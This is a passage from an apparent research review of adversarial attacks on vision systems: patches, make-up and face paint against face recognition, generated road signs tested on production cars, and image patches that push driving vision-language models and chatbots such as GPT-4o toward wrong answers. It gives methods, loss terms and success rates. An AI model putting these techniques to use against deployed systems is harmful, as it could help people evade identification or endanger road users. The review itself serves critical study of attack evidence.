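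They also altered 4,069 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild and submitted the dataset's 6,000 test pairs to four commercial services. They submitted each pair only once and did not use the answers to design the alterations. Half the pairs show the same person twice, so guessing would score 50%. Amazon's accuracy fell from 99.47% to 69.28%, Microsoft's from 98.12% to 70.93%, Baidu's from 97.72% to 72.07% and Face++'s from 96.95% to 73.90%. This is strong evidence that commercial face recognition in 2020 shared weaknesses with models that a university group could train.

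Zhong and Deng's transfer results are much weaker evidence about attacks through a camera than about digital attacks. Their alterations were digital noise that people could barely see, and Sharif and colleagues found that printing and scanning changed pixels by more than twice as much. When Zhong and Deng blurred the altered photographs slightly, the accuracy of one of their test models recovered from 54.15% to 77.95%, and a camera slightly out of focus might have the same effect.

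DiPA tested transfer physically, on a commercial face recognition camera. It optimised each patch on three public face models (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and displayed the patch on a phone held near the wearer's mouth. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, giving 125 trials per method. The camera failed to identify the wearer correctly in 48% of trials with the standard version and 56% with a version that penalised abrupt changes between pixels. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same screen, reached 24% to 28%.

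*From Pixels to Reality* argues that patches shown on a screen, unlike printed ones, don't need the smoothness penalty. The smoother patches did slightly better on the camera, but the eight-point difference may be chance, since only five people were tested. The paper also states that the wearer is still correctly detected when the screen is black, white or random, but it gives no rates for these controls. Without those rates, it is hard to tell how much of the 24% achieved by the weakest attacks comes from a phone covering part of the face.

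### Road signs on a test track and on office paper

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes the best-documented transfer attack on a car. A team from the car-electronics company Harman trained two small classifiers on German speed-limit signs and used their gradients to design signs that looked weathered but were meant to be classified as a different limit. The team expected fewer than 5% of these designs to fool the car. To avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from different distances and angles, and tested the photographs on a third classifier with a different architecture. About 100 designs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions at which it classified the unmodified sign correctly. The team picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed them and put them up around a test track in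 the Negev desert.

The team drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight, and recorded what the car's sign recogniser reported. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those worked on almost every lap. A sign counted as a success if the recogniser reported the false limit or froze for about a minute. A sign that the car ignored counted as a failure, so the success rate would be higher for an attacker who only wanted to hide the limit.

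The 40% applies only to designs that survived a severe selection. If the printed signs were typical of the 100 that passed the television test, and no rejected design would have worked, the yield would be about 40 in 1,500, or under 3%. The team did not test any rejected designs on the track, so the true yield could be higher, and it is unclear how much the television test helped. The team also tested only one car model, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested four.

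*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent sign attack that confines the pattern to a narrow band along the sign's edge, where it is less conspicuous, and leaves the number or symbol clear. A network trained against one classifier at a time fills in the band and matches its colour and texture to the sign. The digital designs had success rates of 80% to 92% against the classifiers they were made to fool. The best rate against other classifiers was 74.0%, but that test used only designs that had already fooled their original target. Designs made to fool three of the four classifiers did poorly against the fourth, a simpler network called GTSRB-CNN.

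For the physical test, Ji and colleagues took the designs made for GTSRB-CNN that had transferred best, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The printed designs fooled GTSRB-CNN in 78.3% of photographs and the other three classifiers in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four classifiers had recognised the unaltered signs under the same conditions, so the drop of roughly 27 to 35 percentage points measures how much less effective the same printed designs are on a different model. Few studies isolate this effect.

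The test conditions were easy for the attack. The camera was 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the sign and at most 15° off-centre, and the researchers cropped the pictures to the sign. A sign 20 cm wide at 1.5 metres fills as much of the picture as a 60 cm sign at 4.5 metres, and a car should recognise a sign well before it gets that close. All four classifiers were also trained on the same photographs, an advantage that an outsider attacking a manufacturer's system would not have.

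### Transformers and driving models that answer in words

Most of these attacks use convolutional networks as both source and target. Newer face models are often transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues tested both kinds with face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). They used gradients to choose the colours, width and angle of stripes or chevrons, picked the patterns that worked best across models, and painted them on 20 people. The results come from 1,120 photographs in five poses. The table gives accuracy in matching photographs of the same person for eight of the ten models. The chevrons in the last column were designed on TransFace.

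| Model | Type | No paint | Random pattern | Optimised chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on WebFace | Convolutional | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet-50 | Convolutional | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet-100 | Convolutional | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet-18 | Convolutional | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
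| SwinFace | Transformer | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

With the painted faces, two convolutional models held up at least as well as all three transformers, which doesn't support Borsukiewicz and colleagues' general conclusion that transformers are significantly more robust. FaceNet was unusually weak, losing about half its accuracy to a pattern designed on a transformer that lost only nine points. As with the forehead patch, a high transfer rate to FaceNet is therefore poor evidence that a design will work on a current product.

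Borsukiewicz and colleagues made recognition easier by taking all of a person's pictures on one day in even light and setting the models' thresholds on pictures from the same session. Several participants said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, which suggests that systems with strict thresholds may be easier to evade in everyday use.

In driving, some experimental systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and describes the scene or recommends an action in words. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three of them in the driving simulator CARLA. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed. They designed each patch with about 6,000 queries to one model and then showed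 it to the other two. The success rates, in per cent of frames, were:

| Designed on | Tested on Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The paper's main result is a transfer rate of 73% to 91%. This rate is a patch's success on the target model divided by its success on the source model, so for the same success on the target, a patch that was weaker on its source gets a higher rate. One entry also doesn't follow this formula. The LeapVAD patch succeeded slightly more often on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so its ratio should be 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's own success figure of 84.4.

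The error affects an explanation by Fernandez and colleagues, who argue that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use versions of CLIP, a common image encoder. In the raw rates, transfer is strongest between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, and correcting the ratio gives the same result. The differences are small, and each cell is based on only five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames. The study compared drives with the patches to drives with no patch, not to drives with an ordinary advertisement in the same place. Still, it shows that a query attack on one such model can transfer to others in simulation, losing about 10 to 25 points in most pairings.

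Success is lower when the attacker has no driving model to develop the patch on and wants one specific error. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) pasted patches digitally into 992 street scenes and tried to make general-purpose models respond as if the scene contained a stop sign. They used several image encoders as substitutes for the target models and matched the patched scene's embedding to that of a picture of the desired scene, using random crops that always included the patch. On six models, all since superseded, success rates ranged from 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4 to 40.3% on GPT-4o. Two older patch methods never exceeded 8.8%. An earlier attack that also matched embeddings reached 13.4% to 34.3%, so the choice of objective probably accounts for most of the improvement over the older patch methods, as it did for faces.

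*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports much higher rates for faint digital changes to driving videos: 96.5% on Qwen2.5-VL, 83% on Video-LLaVA and 47.1% on Dolphins, the only one of the three made for driving. The paper judges success by how few words the model's answers before and after the attack have in common, so a harmless change in the description can count. Also, nobody could put this kind of noise on a real street.

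### Is transfer the most realistic threat?

Zhong and Deng argue that transfer attacks are more practical than the alternatives, because operators keep their networks secret and can limit or detect heavy querying. *From Pixels to Reality* relies on transfer for similar reasons. A finished design does not need queries, but the argument also assumes that the attacker has a similar enough substitute model, can tell in advance which design will work, and loses little when one fails.

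The assumption about substitutes is reasonable for faces, because public models and photograph collections are plentiful and the four commercial services all proved vulnerable to designs made on other models. But the choice of substitute matters. The patches that Wang, Yao and colleagues designed with a diffusion model on FaceNet alone succeeded in at most 6% of cases on three commercial services. For road signs, outsiders have less information for building a substitute, because they don't know what photographs or sign categories a manufacturer used.

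There is also no reliable measure of when two models are similar enough for an attack to transfer. Zhu and colleagues write that the causes of transfer are still not completely understood, and list earlier explanations based on the substitute's architecture, its accuracy and its boundaries between classes. They propose instead that an image transfers well when it no longer resembles the training pictures of its true class, because every model then classifies it poorly. They retrained substitutes so that their gradients pointed away from those pictures, or towards pictures of the class the attacker wanted, and improved on the previous best method by up to 40%. In one example, the altered picture of a tree frog began to look like corn. If they are right, a substitute that has learned similar categories may be more useful to an attacker than one with the same architecture.

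Predicting which design will work is hard. Designs can be tested on a model that played no part in the search, and the Harman team did this thoroughly, yet about 60% of the signs they printed failed on the car. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to simulate the face paint. The simulation predicted an average accuracy of 26% for their best pattern, but the actual figure was 80%. It ranked the three painted patterns in the right order, so it may help an attacker choose between designs but not judge whether any of them is good enough.

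How much a failed attempt matters depends on the setting. If each pre-screened sign has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, three signs give a 78% chance that at least one works. At the 5% that the Harman team first feared, an attacker would need 14 signs for an even chance. These figures are optimistic for the attacker because designs made with the same substitute models are likely to fail together. At a door that locks after a few attempts or has a guard beside it, the attacker may not get a second attempt.

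Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can see the result, and each attempt is then effectively a query. The Harman team could read the recogniser's output from the car's internal data network. Someone who paints their face to avoid a street camera can't see the system's output and may never learn that the pattern failed.

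## Generative attacks: what an image generator adds

A generative attack searches only among pictures that an image generator can produce. This restriction is called the generative prior. In statistics, a prior is an assumption made before seeing the evidence, and here the assumption is that a good pattern resembles the generator's training pictures.

A generator cannot produce most of the patterns that a pixel search could find, but researchers claim that the patterns it does produce may look more natural to people, transfer better to other models, or survive printing and changes of view better. An attack can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, a patch that looks like a real flower may fool only the model it was designed on.

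### Spectacle frames and make-up

Researchers first used generators to make attacks look natural. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif and colleagues used a GAN instead of the pixel search that had produced their 2016 spectacle frames. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they trained the generator on many pictures of real frames. It had to produce frames that the GAN's discriminator classified as real and that made the face recognition model fail. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that the frames were meant to work for any wearer. Most later generative attacks leave the generator unchanged and search only over its input.

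The GAN alone did not make the frames physically robust, so the team added three other methods, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that the team tested the result on two face models, VGG-Face and OpenFace, both digitally and with people wearing the frames.

Make-up is another way to put a pattern on a face without attracting much attention. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) used a substitute model to find where make-up would best hide each participant's identity, and a make-up artist then copied the design onto the participant's face. The target system identified participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with the designed make-up. Random make-up accounts for about 13.8 points of the fall and the design for another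 32.5. Few physical studies include a control like the random make-up. But the system failed to identify the bare faces in more than half the frames, so a better one might be harder to evade.

This attack's digital designs came from an ordinary virtual make-up program, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain, so it did not need a neural image generator. They also describe two attacks that did use generators. Lin and colleagues used CycleGAN, in which one GAN adds make-up to a photograph and another removes it, and make-up artists applied the results by hand. Adv-Makeup generates eye shadow and blends it into the surrounding skin. It uses a separate training strategy to make the eye shadow work on unseen models, so its designers did not expect a natural look alone to make the attack transfer.

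### The same patch area with and without a generator

The best evidence on transfer comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GenAP. Xiao, Gao and colleagues compared GenAP with a pixel search that used the same substitute models, photographs and patch area, shaped like a spectacle frame. The pixel search included momentum, varied inputs and gradient smoothing.

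GenAP uses StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces. At each step it generates a whole face, cuts out the part under the mask and pastes it onto the attacker's photograph, so the final patch looks like a piece of another face. It then uses the substitute's gradients to adjust the latent vector, which can change details such as eye colour or eyebrow thickness.

The table gives digital success rates, as percentages, for patches designed on ArcFace. Xiao and colleagues used 400 pairs of CelebA-HQ photographs for each goal. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

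| Target | Dodging, pixels | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pixels | Impersonation, GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (substitute) | 100 | 99.75 | 100 | 100 |
| CosFace | 29.75 | 61.0 | 36.75 | 58.25 |
| FaceNet | 70.5 | 93.75 | 27.25 | 46.25 |
| Face++ | 16.25 | 79.75 | 19.0 | 34.25 |
| Aliyun | 73.5 | 99.0 | 6.5 | 17.0 |

Both methods almost always fooled the substitute model, so they differ in how well their patches transfer. On Face++, the generator raised the success rate of dodging by 63.5 percentage points but that of impersonation by only 15.25. A second, respirator-shaped patch area gave similar results on the models the team ran itself.

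GenAP's advantage in impersonation shrinks when the pixel search has a better starting point. The search in the table began with the attacker's own face. When it began with the target's face instead, its success on Face++ rose to 25.25%, which reduced GenAP's lead to nine percentage points. Pasting the target's eye region onto the attacker, with no search, succeeded in 24.25% of cases. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, pasting succeeded in 17.75% of cases and GenAP in 21.25%, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 pairs.

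The dodging results lack a baseline of this kind. GenAP covers part of the attacker's face with someone else's features, which may be enough to hide an identity even without a search. Kaznacheev and colleagues often hid an identity by pasting on a strip of a stranger's forehead. Pasting in a random generated eye region would have shown how much of the 79.75% dodging result on Face++ came from the search.

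The settings may also have favoured the generator in the dodging test. In an impersonation test, Xiao and colleagues found that pixel patches transferred best when each pixel value could change by at most about 40 levels out of 255, and worse when larger changes were allowed. They state in the main text that they used this limit throughout, but in the appendix they list a limit of 255 for dodging, which allows any change. If the appendix is right and dodging has a similar optimum, the pixel search was at a disadvantage.

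GenAP's advantage also depended on the substitute. With FaceNet as the substitute, it did worse at impersonation on CelebA-HQ than the pixel search that started from the target's face. Its success rate was 27.5% against 30.0% on ArcFace, 24.5% against 33.0% on CosFace and 12.5% against 17.25% on Face++. It also fooled FaceNet itself less often, at 90.25% against 97.75%, so the generator's outputs may include fewer good solutions for that model. With the same substitute, GenAP remained far ahead in dodging, raising success on Face++ from 7.75% to 56.75%.

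Adding varied inputs to GenAP did not generally help. For patches designed on ArcFace, it lowered the dodging success rate on Face++ from 79.75% to 66.0%. A generator and varied inputs both keep a patch from fitting the substitute model too closely, so their benefits probably overlap.

In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames designed on ArcFace to impersonate three people. Xiao and colleagues compared 100 video frames of him with each person's photograph. GenAP with varied inputs gave a higher average cosine similarity than the pixel search in five of the six pairings of person and target model. For the first person on CosFace, the average was 0.272 with GenAP and 0.168 with the pixel search.

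They did not report how often the similarity passed a threshold. The highest average similarity was 0.334, on FaceNet. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required 0.409 on FaceNet to keep false acceptances to 1%. If the FaceNet version in the earlier study needed a similar score, the volunteer would not have passed as any of the three people in an average frame. The test suggests that the generator's advantage persists after printing, but it doesn't show a successful physical impersonation.

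### Why the car generator failed

GenAP's patches may transfer between models because the attack searches over fewer numbers, which makes it harder to exploit one model's peculiarities. They may also transfer because they contain facial features. Every face model has to respond to eyebrows and eyelids, so two models may react to these more similarly than to an unfamiliar texture.

Xiao and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing the face generator with two others of the same design, one trained on pictures of cars and one with random parameters. The table gives the impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ in per cent, again with ArcFace as the substitute.

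| What the attacker searches | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 100 | 36.75 | 27.25 |
| Generator with random parameters | 26.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generator trained on cars | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.75 |
| Generator trained on faces | 100 | 58.25 | 46.25 |

Patches from the car generator fooled the substitute model almost every time, but they transferred much worse than patches from the pixel search. If a small search space were enough to improve transfer, the car generator's patches should have transferred better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the facial content.

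Another experiment counts against the idea that a smaller search space is better. StyleGAN2 accepts input in several forms, called latent spaces, some of which give the search more freedom than others. When GenAP searched Z, the most restrictive of the main latent spaces, it fooled ArcFace in only 41.75% of cases and CosFace in 11.25%. When it searched W+, which has far more adjustable numbers, the rates were 100% and 57.5%. The search needs enough freedom to fool the substitute model while still producing something like a face.

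The baselines fit this explanation too. The pixel search transferred better when it started from the target person's face, and the pasted eye region transferred without any search. Both put the target person's features into the picture.

Using an image generator also makes it harder to say what counts as an attack. Xiao and colleagues placed generated squares on tiny photographs from the ten-category CIFAR-10 collection to make classifiers give a chosen wrong label. When the square covered 56% of the photograph, an ordinary generated picture of the chosen category succeeded in 75% to 81% of cases, with no adversarial search. Naming the object that fills most of the picture is hardly a mistake. When the square covered 25%, the ordinary picture succeeded in 30% to 34% of cases and the searched one in 78% to 85% on models not used in the search, so the search clearly helped. Without this comparison,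 a reader could not tell how much of the success came from the adversarial design and how much from simply adding a picture of the chosen category.

### Traffic signs from a text prompt

This problem is more serious for road signs because a text-to-image diffusion model can draw a stop sign on request. Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, used this ability to create the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack. The prompt names a stop sign but changes the features by which people recognise it. *MAGIC* (2024), a later attack that builds on NDD, lists these features as shape, colour, text and pattern. For instance, a prompt might ask for a square or blue stop sign.

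NDD generates pictures without using the target model's outputs or a substitute model's gradients. Even with prompts meant to remove all four features, detectors reported a stop sign in 32% of the pictures. Sato and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model includes details that people overlook but that other models have also learned to associate with stop signs. They printed some of the pictures and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% of them as stop signs. That rate is high for an attack that involves no search, but a detection is an error only if people don't see a stop sign in the picture. *MAGIC* also reports practical obstacles to deploying NDD in the real world.

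DiffSign, the attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, adds a search. It adjusts the random noise from which the diffusion model starts and part of the model's text input, using the gradients of a YOLOv5 detector. The search reduces

L = Lₛ + λ · L_d,

where L_d measures how far the detector is from reporting the chosen sign, Lₛ measures how far the picture is from its intended disguise, and λ sets the balance. For each of the boxes that overlap the picture most, the program computes max(0, τ − c)², where c is the detector's confidence in the chosen sign and τ is its threshold. L_d is the average of these values. If τ were 0.5, a box with a confidence of 0.3 would add 0.04 and a box above 0.5 would add nothing. Lₛ uses CLIP to compare the picture with a description of the disguise alone, such as a ghost painted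 on a board.

The diffusion model rarely produced a successful attack without the detector's gradients. In digital tests, removing the detector term L_d cut the success rate to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed-limit signs. Removing the disguise term Lₛ left the rates almost unchanged, at 88.6% and 81.7%, but many of the pictures then contained visible text such as "STOP" and so hardly qualified as attacks.

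For the physical tests, the team printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. On average, the detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames. That average combines two very different results:

| Sign the detector was meant to report | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

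These rates appear to be for YOLOv5, the detector used to design the posters, so they are white-box results. In transfer tests on six other detectors, on a sunny day with the camera facing the poster, the stop-sign posters succeeded in 64% to 100% of frames. The weakest result was on YOLOv4, where success fell to 17% beyond 25 metres.

The strongest evidence comes from tests on two production cars. The team drove past posters designed to make the car detect a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, ten times for each arrangement, while an observer watched the car's display. The intended sign appeared in 97% of passes. This figure is imprecise because it probably reflects one failure in a few dozen passes. Still, the result shows that a generated design can transfer physically to cars whose models the attacker cannot inspect. The team did not test stop signs on these cars because one of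 them does not recognise stop signs.

DiffSign also needs a generator that has learned what the sign looks like. In digital tests without extra style guidance, it succeeded in 82.2% of cases for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed-limit signs, which the DiffSign team believed were missing from the diffusion model's training pictures. This resembles the car generator's failure on faces. When the search started from a picture of the real speed-limit sign and replaced the number with, say, a robot, success rose to 82.5%. Starting from another reference picture gave 65.7%. The first remedy supplies the missing features directly, but the design then begins as a real sign.

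The evidence that generated pictures are more physically robust is weaker. DiffSign took 27 minutes to produce a design, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two pixel attacks. The paper attributes the shorter time to generated pictures being naturally robust and so needing fewer simulated transformations. But DiffSign's search still used some, and the paper does not compare generated and pixel designs made with the same number of transformations, so DiffSign's success on posters cannot be attributed to the generator alone.

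In a digital comparison across eight detectors, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7%, against 17.0% for the pixel attack of Zhao and colleagues. The pixel patches succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLOv3, the detector they were designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any other, which suggests severe overfitting. This comparison is less controlled than the one for GenAP because the two attacks used different substitute models and the DiffSign team tested ready-made patches from Zhao and colleagues.

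### When a generated sign is just a sign

To check whether people would see a sign too, the DiffSign team asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign of the relevant type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. The last column of the table gives the average success rate across the eight detectors in the digital tests.

| Picture | Seen as a real sign | Likely in daily life | Detected as a stop sign |
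|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | – | – |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% | 45.8% |
| NDD, without the word | 26% | 18% | 15.3% |
| Pixel patch of Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% | 82.7% |

The 68% figure holds only for pictures that contain the word "STOP", though the paper at one point applies it to NDD in general. Without the word, far fewer people saw a stop sign, and far fewer detectors reported one. Much of NDD's apparent success comes from pictures that most people also took for stop signs.

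A stricter success rate would count only cases in which the detector reports a sign and a person does not. If the two judgements were independent, DiffSign's rate would be 0.827 × 0.79, or 65%. NDD's rate would be 15% with the word (0.458 × 0.32) and 11% without it (0.153 × 0.74). This correction removes about a fifth of DiffSign's success rate and two thirds of NDD's rate with the word. The true rates are probably lower, because detectors are also likely to report signs in the pictures that look most like signs to people.

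A second experiment helps explain the difference. The team wrote prompts that removed one feature of a stop sign at a time, made three pictures for each prompt and showed them to 100 people. Without the text, 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector reported one in 82% of tests. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. People rely heavily on the word, while the detector depends more on shape and colour, so an attacker gets the widest gap between human and detector recognition by removing the word. Even when the prompt removed all the features, 16% of people still recognised the sign.

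The wording of the survey question makes the 21% for DiffSign hard to interpret. Someone who sees a red octagon with a panda in the middle may take it for a stop sign that somebody has painted over and still answer that it is not a real one. The figure therefore indicates how many people might obey the picture, and probably understates how many would see why a detector reported a stop sign. Participants also judged still pictures, which is easier than judging a roadside poster from a moving car. There are no separate figures for the speed-limit and children-crossing posters that fooled the production cars.

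A forged sign that people would also obey can make a car brake, but it reveals little about the weaknesses of the car's model, because a stolen stop sign would do the same. To support a claim about robustness, a study of generated signs should at least report how many people recognise the designs it tests. A natural appearance can also help a sign evade automated defences, and DiffSign partly evaded three programs that look for patches.

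### Whole faces from diffusion models

Recent diffusion attacks on face recognition mostly alter a complete photograph. *ADV-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) takes photographs of two people and edits the first so that a face model accepts it as the second. It adds a small set of adjustable parameters to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tunes them for each pair over 65 steps, using the gradients of three face models. It limits the edit to the face and blends the result back into the original photograph. The final test uses a fourth face model that was not used in the tuning.

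*DiffAttack*, by the same two researchers, uses nearly the same method but lets the diffusion model alter the whole picture. *Flux-Guard* is meant to protect privacy on social media. It first makes an edit that the user requests, such as lipstick or a new hair colour, and then changes the face so that recognition software identifies it as someone else.

| Attack | Photographs | Average success | Success on FaceNet | Physical test |
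|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-TGD | FFHQ and CelebA-HQ | 85.90% | 63.40% | None |
| DiffAttack | FFHQ and CelebA-HQ | 84.86% | 62.63% | None |
| Flux-Guard | CelebA-HQ | 86.5% | 62.9% | None |
| Flux-Guard | LADN (varied make-up and poses) | 75.6% | 49.3% | None |

The first two rows are not independent evidence, because each of the eight success rates behind DiffAttack's average equals the corresponding Adv-TGD rate multiplied by 0.988. The test used 1,000 pairs from each collection, so counting successes would give rates that are multiples of 0.1%, as Adv-TGD's are. DiffAttack's rates, such as 87.72%, do not fit that pattern.

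FaceNet was the hardest of the four models to fool in all three attacks, although forehead patches and face paint had fooled it unusually easily. This is probably because those earlier attacks aimed at dodging, while these three aim at impersonation. GenAP tested both goals and found a similar difference. Its patches designed on ArcFace fooled FaceNet more often than they fooled CosFace in dodging, but less often in impersonation.

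All three attacks were tested at a threshold meant to accept one stranger in 100, which is lenient for a lock. In Ahmadieh and Karimian's test, unaltered photographs passed as the target person in 4.31% of cases on average, and in 13.6% of cases for CelebA-HQ photographs on one model, MobileFace. Identification was harder than verification. When Wang, Wang and colleagues searched a gallery of about 500 people, the chosen person ranked first for 58.5% of their edited photographs on average, and for 26.3% on FaceNet. For the commercial services, the papers report similarity scores but no success rates, so it is unclear how many faces the services would have accepted.

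The evidence that these faces look natural is also indirect, because the three papers use formulas to compare the edited pictures with real or original ones and report no survey like the one for DiffSign. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that giving more weight to visual quality made their attack less successful. A diffusion model can make an adversarial face look better, but the attacker still has to trade off appearance against the attack's success.

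As the table shows, nobody tested these three attacks physically. Each produces a photograph in which the jaw, eyes and skin may all have changed, and a person cannot wear those changes like a patch or make-up. Like the synthetic faces of Kim and colleagues, the attacks apply most directly to systems that accept uploaded pictures. Ahmadieh and Karimian found that their changes affected broad facial structure more than fine texture, which might help them survive printing or a blurry camera. An attacker would still have to hold up the print or a screen and get it past a check for a live face.

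## From a fooled model to a failed system

A printed face that fools a recognition model still has to get past a check for a live person, and a sticker that fools a sign detector still has to change what the car displays or does. An attack succeeds at the system level if the whole product takes the wrong action, or fails to take the right one, by the time it matters. A study therefore has to specify the action and the deadline. For a stop sign, the action could be showing a symbol on the dashboard before the car passes the sign, or stopping the car before the stop line.

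The share of fooled frames does not determine whether the system displays a stop-sign symbol or whether the car stops in time. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 18 of the 20 camera frames taken during an approach, a per-frame attack success rate of 90%. If one detection is enough to display the symbol, it still appears. But if the two detections come five metres from the stop line, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time.

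### Thirty tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks on production cars: RP2, SIB (from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*) and FTE, a 2022 attack that its developers had tried on one unidentified car model. These were the only hiding attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. On the models the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases (the original paper reported 63.5%), SIB in 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8%).

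The team designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the printed signs on the roof of a car park. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. A stop-sign attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it. These cars display a 25 mph limit only once they reach the sign, so an attack on that sign succeeded if the limit did not appear then. The team did not name the car models.

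| Car | Sign | Sign remembered for a minute | Designs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every pass and two succeeded on every pass, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%, and those rates did not reliably predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2, which had the lowest at 18.9%, and SIB produced one success each.

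With only three passes, an attack that works on 63% of passes would still fail every time in about 5% of tests. If the 30 combinations are treated as independent, two successes are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%. That range is far below 51.6%, so the drop is real even if its size is uncertain. The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognisers sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that one tested model represents every car of its brand.

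### Spatial memorisation

Part of the explanation may be what the cars do after they detect a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object that has been out of view for three seconds. The team calls this longer retention spatial memorisation, meaning that the system stores a detected sign with its location and clears it only after the car has passed that spot.

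Let d be the distance from which the model can detect an unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection time after which the system stores a sign. The car covers vt metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) segments, each long enough for the system to store the sign. Let fⱼ be the probability that the attack works in segment j. A hiding attack has to work in all of them, so its system-level success rate is

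SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its rate is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

If both attacks have a per-frame success rate of 50% in each of five segments, hiding succeeds overall with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and appearing with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Field tests rarely use segments of exactly vt metres, so when a study measures rates over n distance ranges, the published formulas raise each range's factor to the power m/n.

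Wang, Xie and colleagues used these formulas to re-score the three hiding attacks on academic detectors, based on photographs of printed signs taken from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Known model, per frame | Known model, system level | Six other models, per frame | Six other models, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
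| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 has a higher system-level score on unfamiliar models than on the one it was designed for, even though its per-frame rate on them is lower. This can happen if the attack works at nearly every distance on some of the six models and hardly at all on others, because the average then includes a few high scores.

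System-level scores can also reverse a ranking. On a known model, SIB's appearing attack fooled only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its system-level score was 87.6%, against 45.1% for hiding. They also make some refinements look less useful. A nested pattern, with one part for long range and another for short range, raised the per-frame rate of an appearing version of RP2 from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%.

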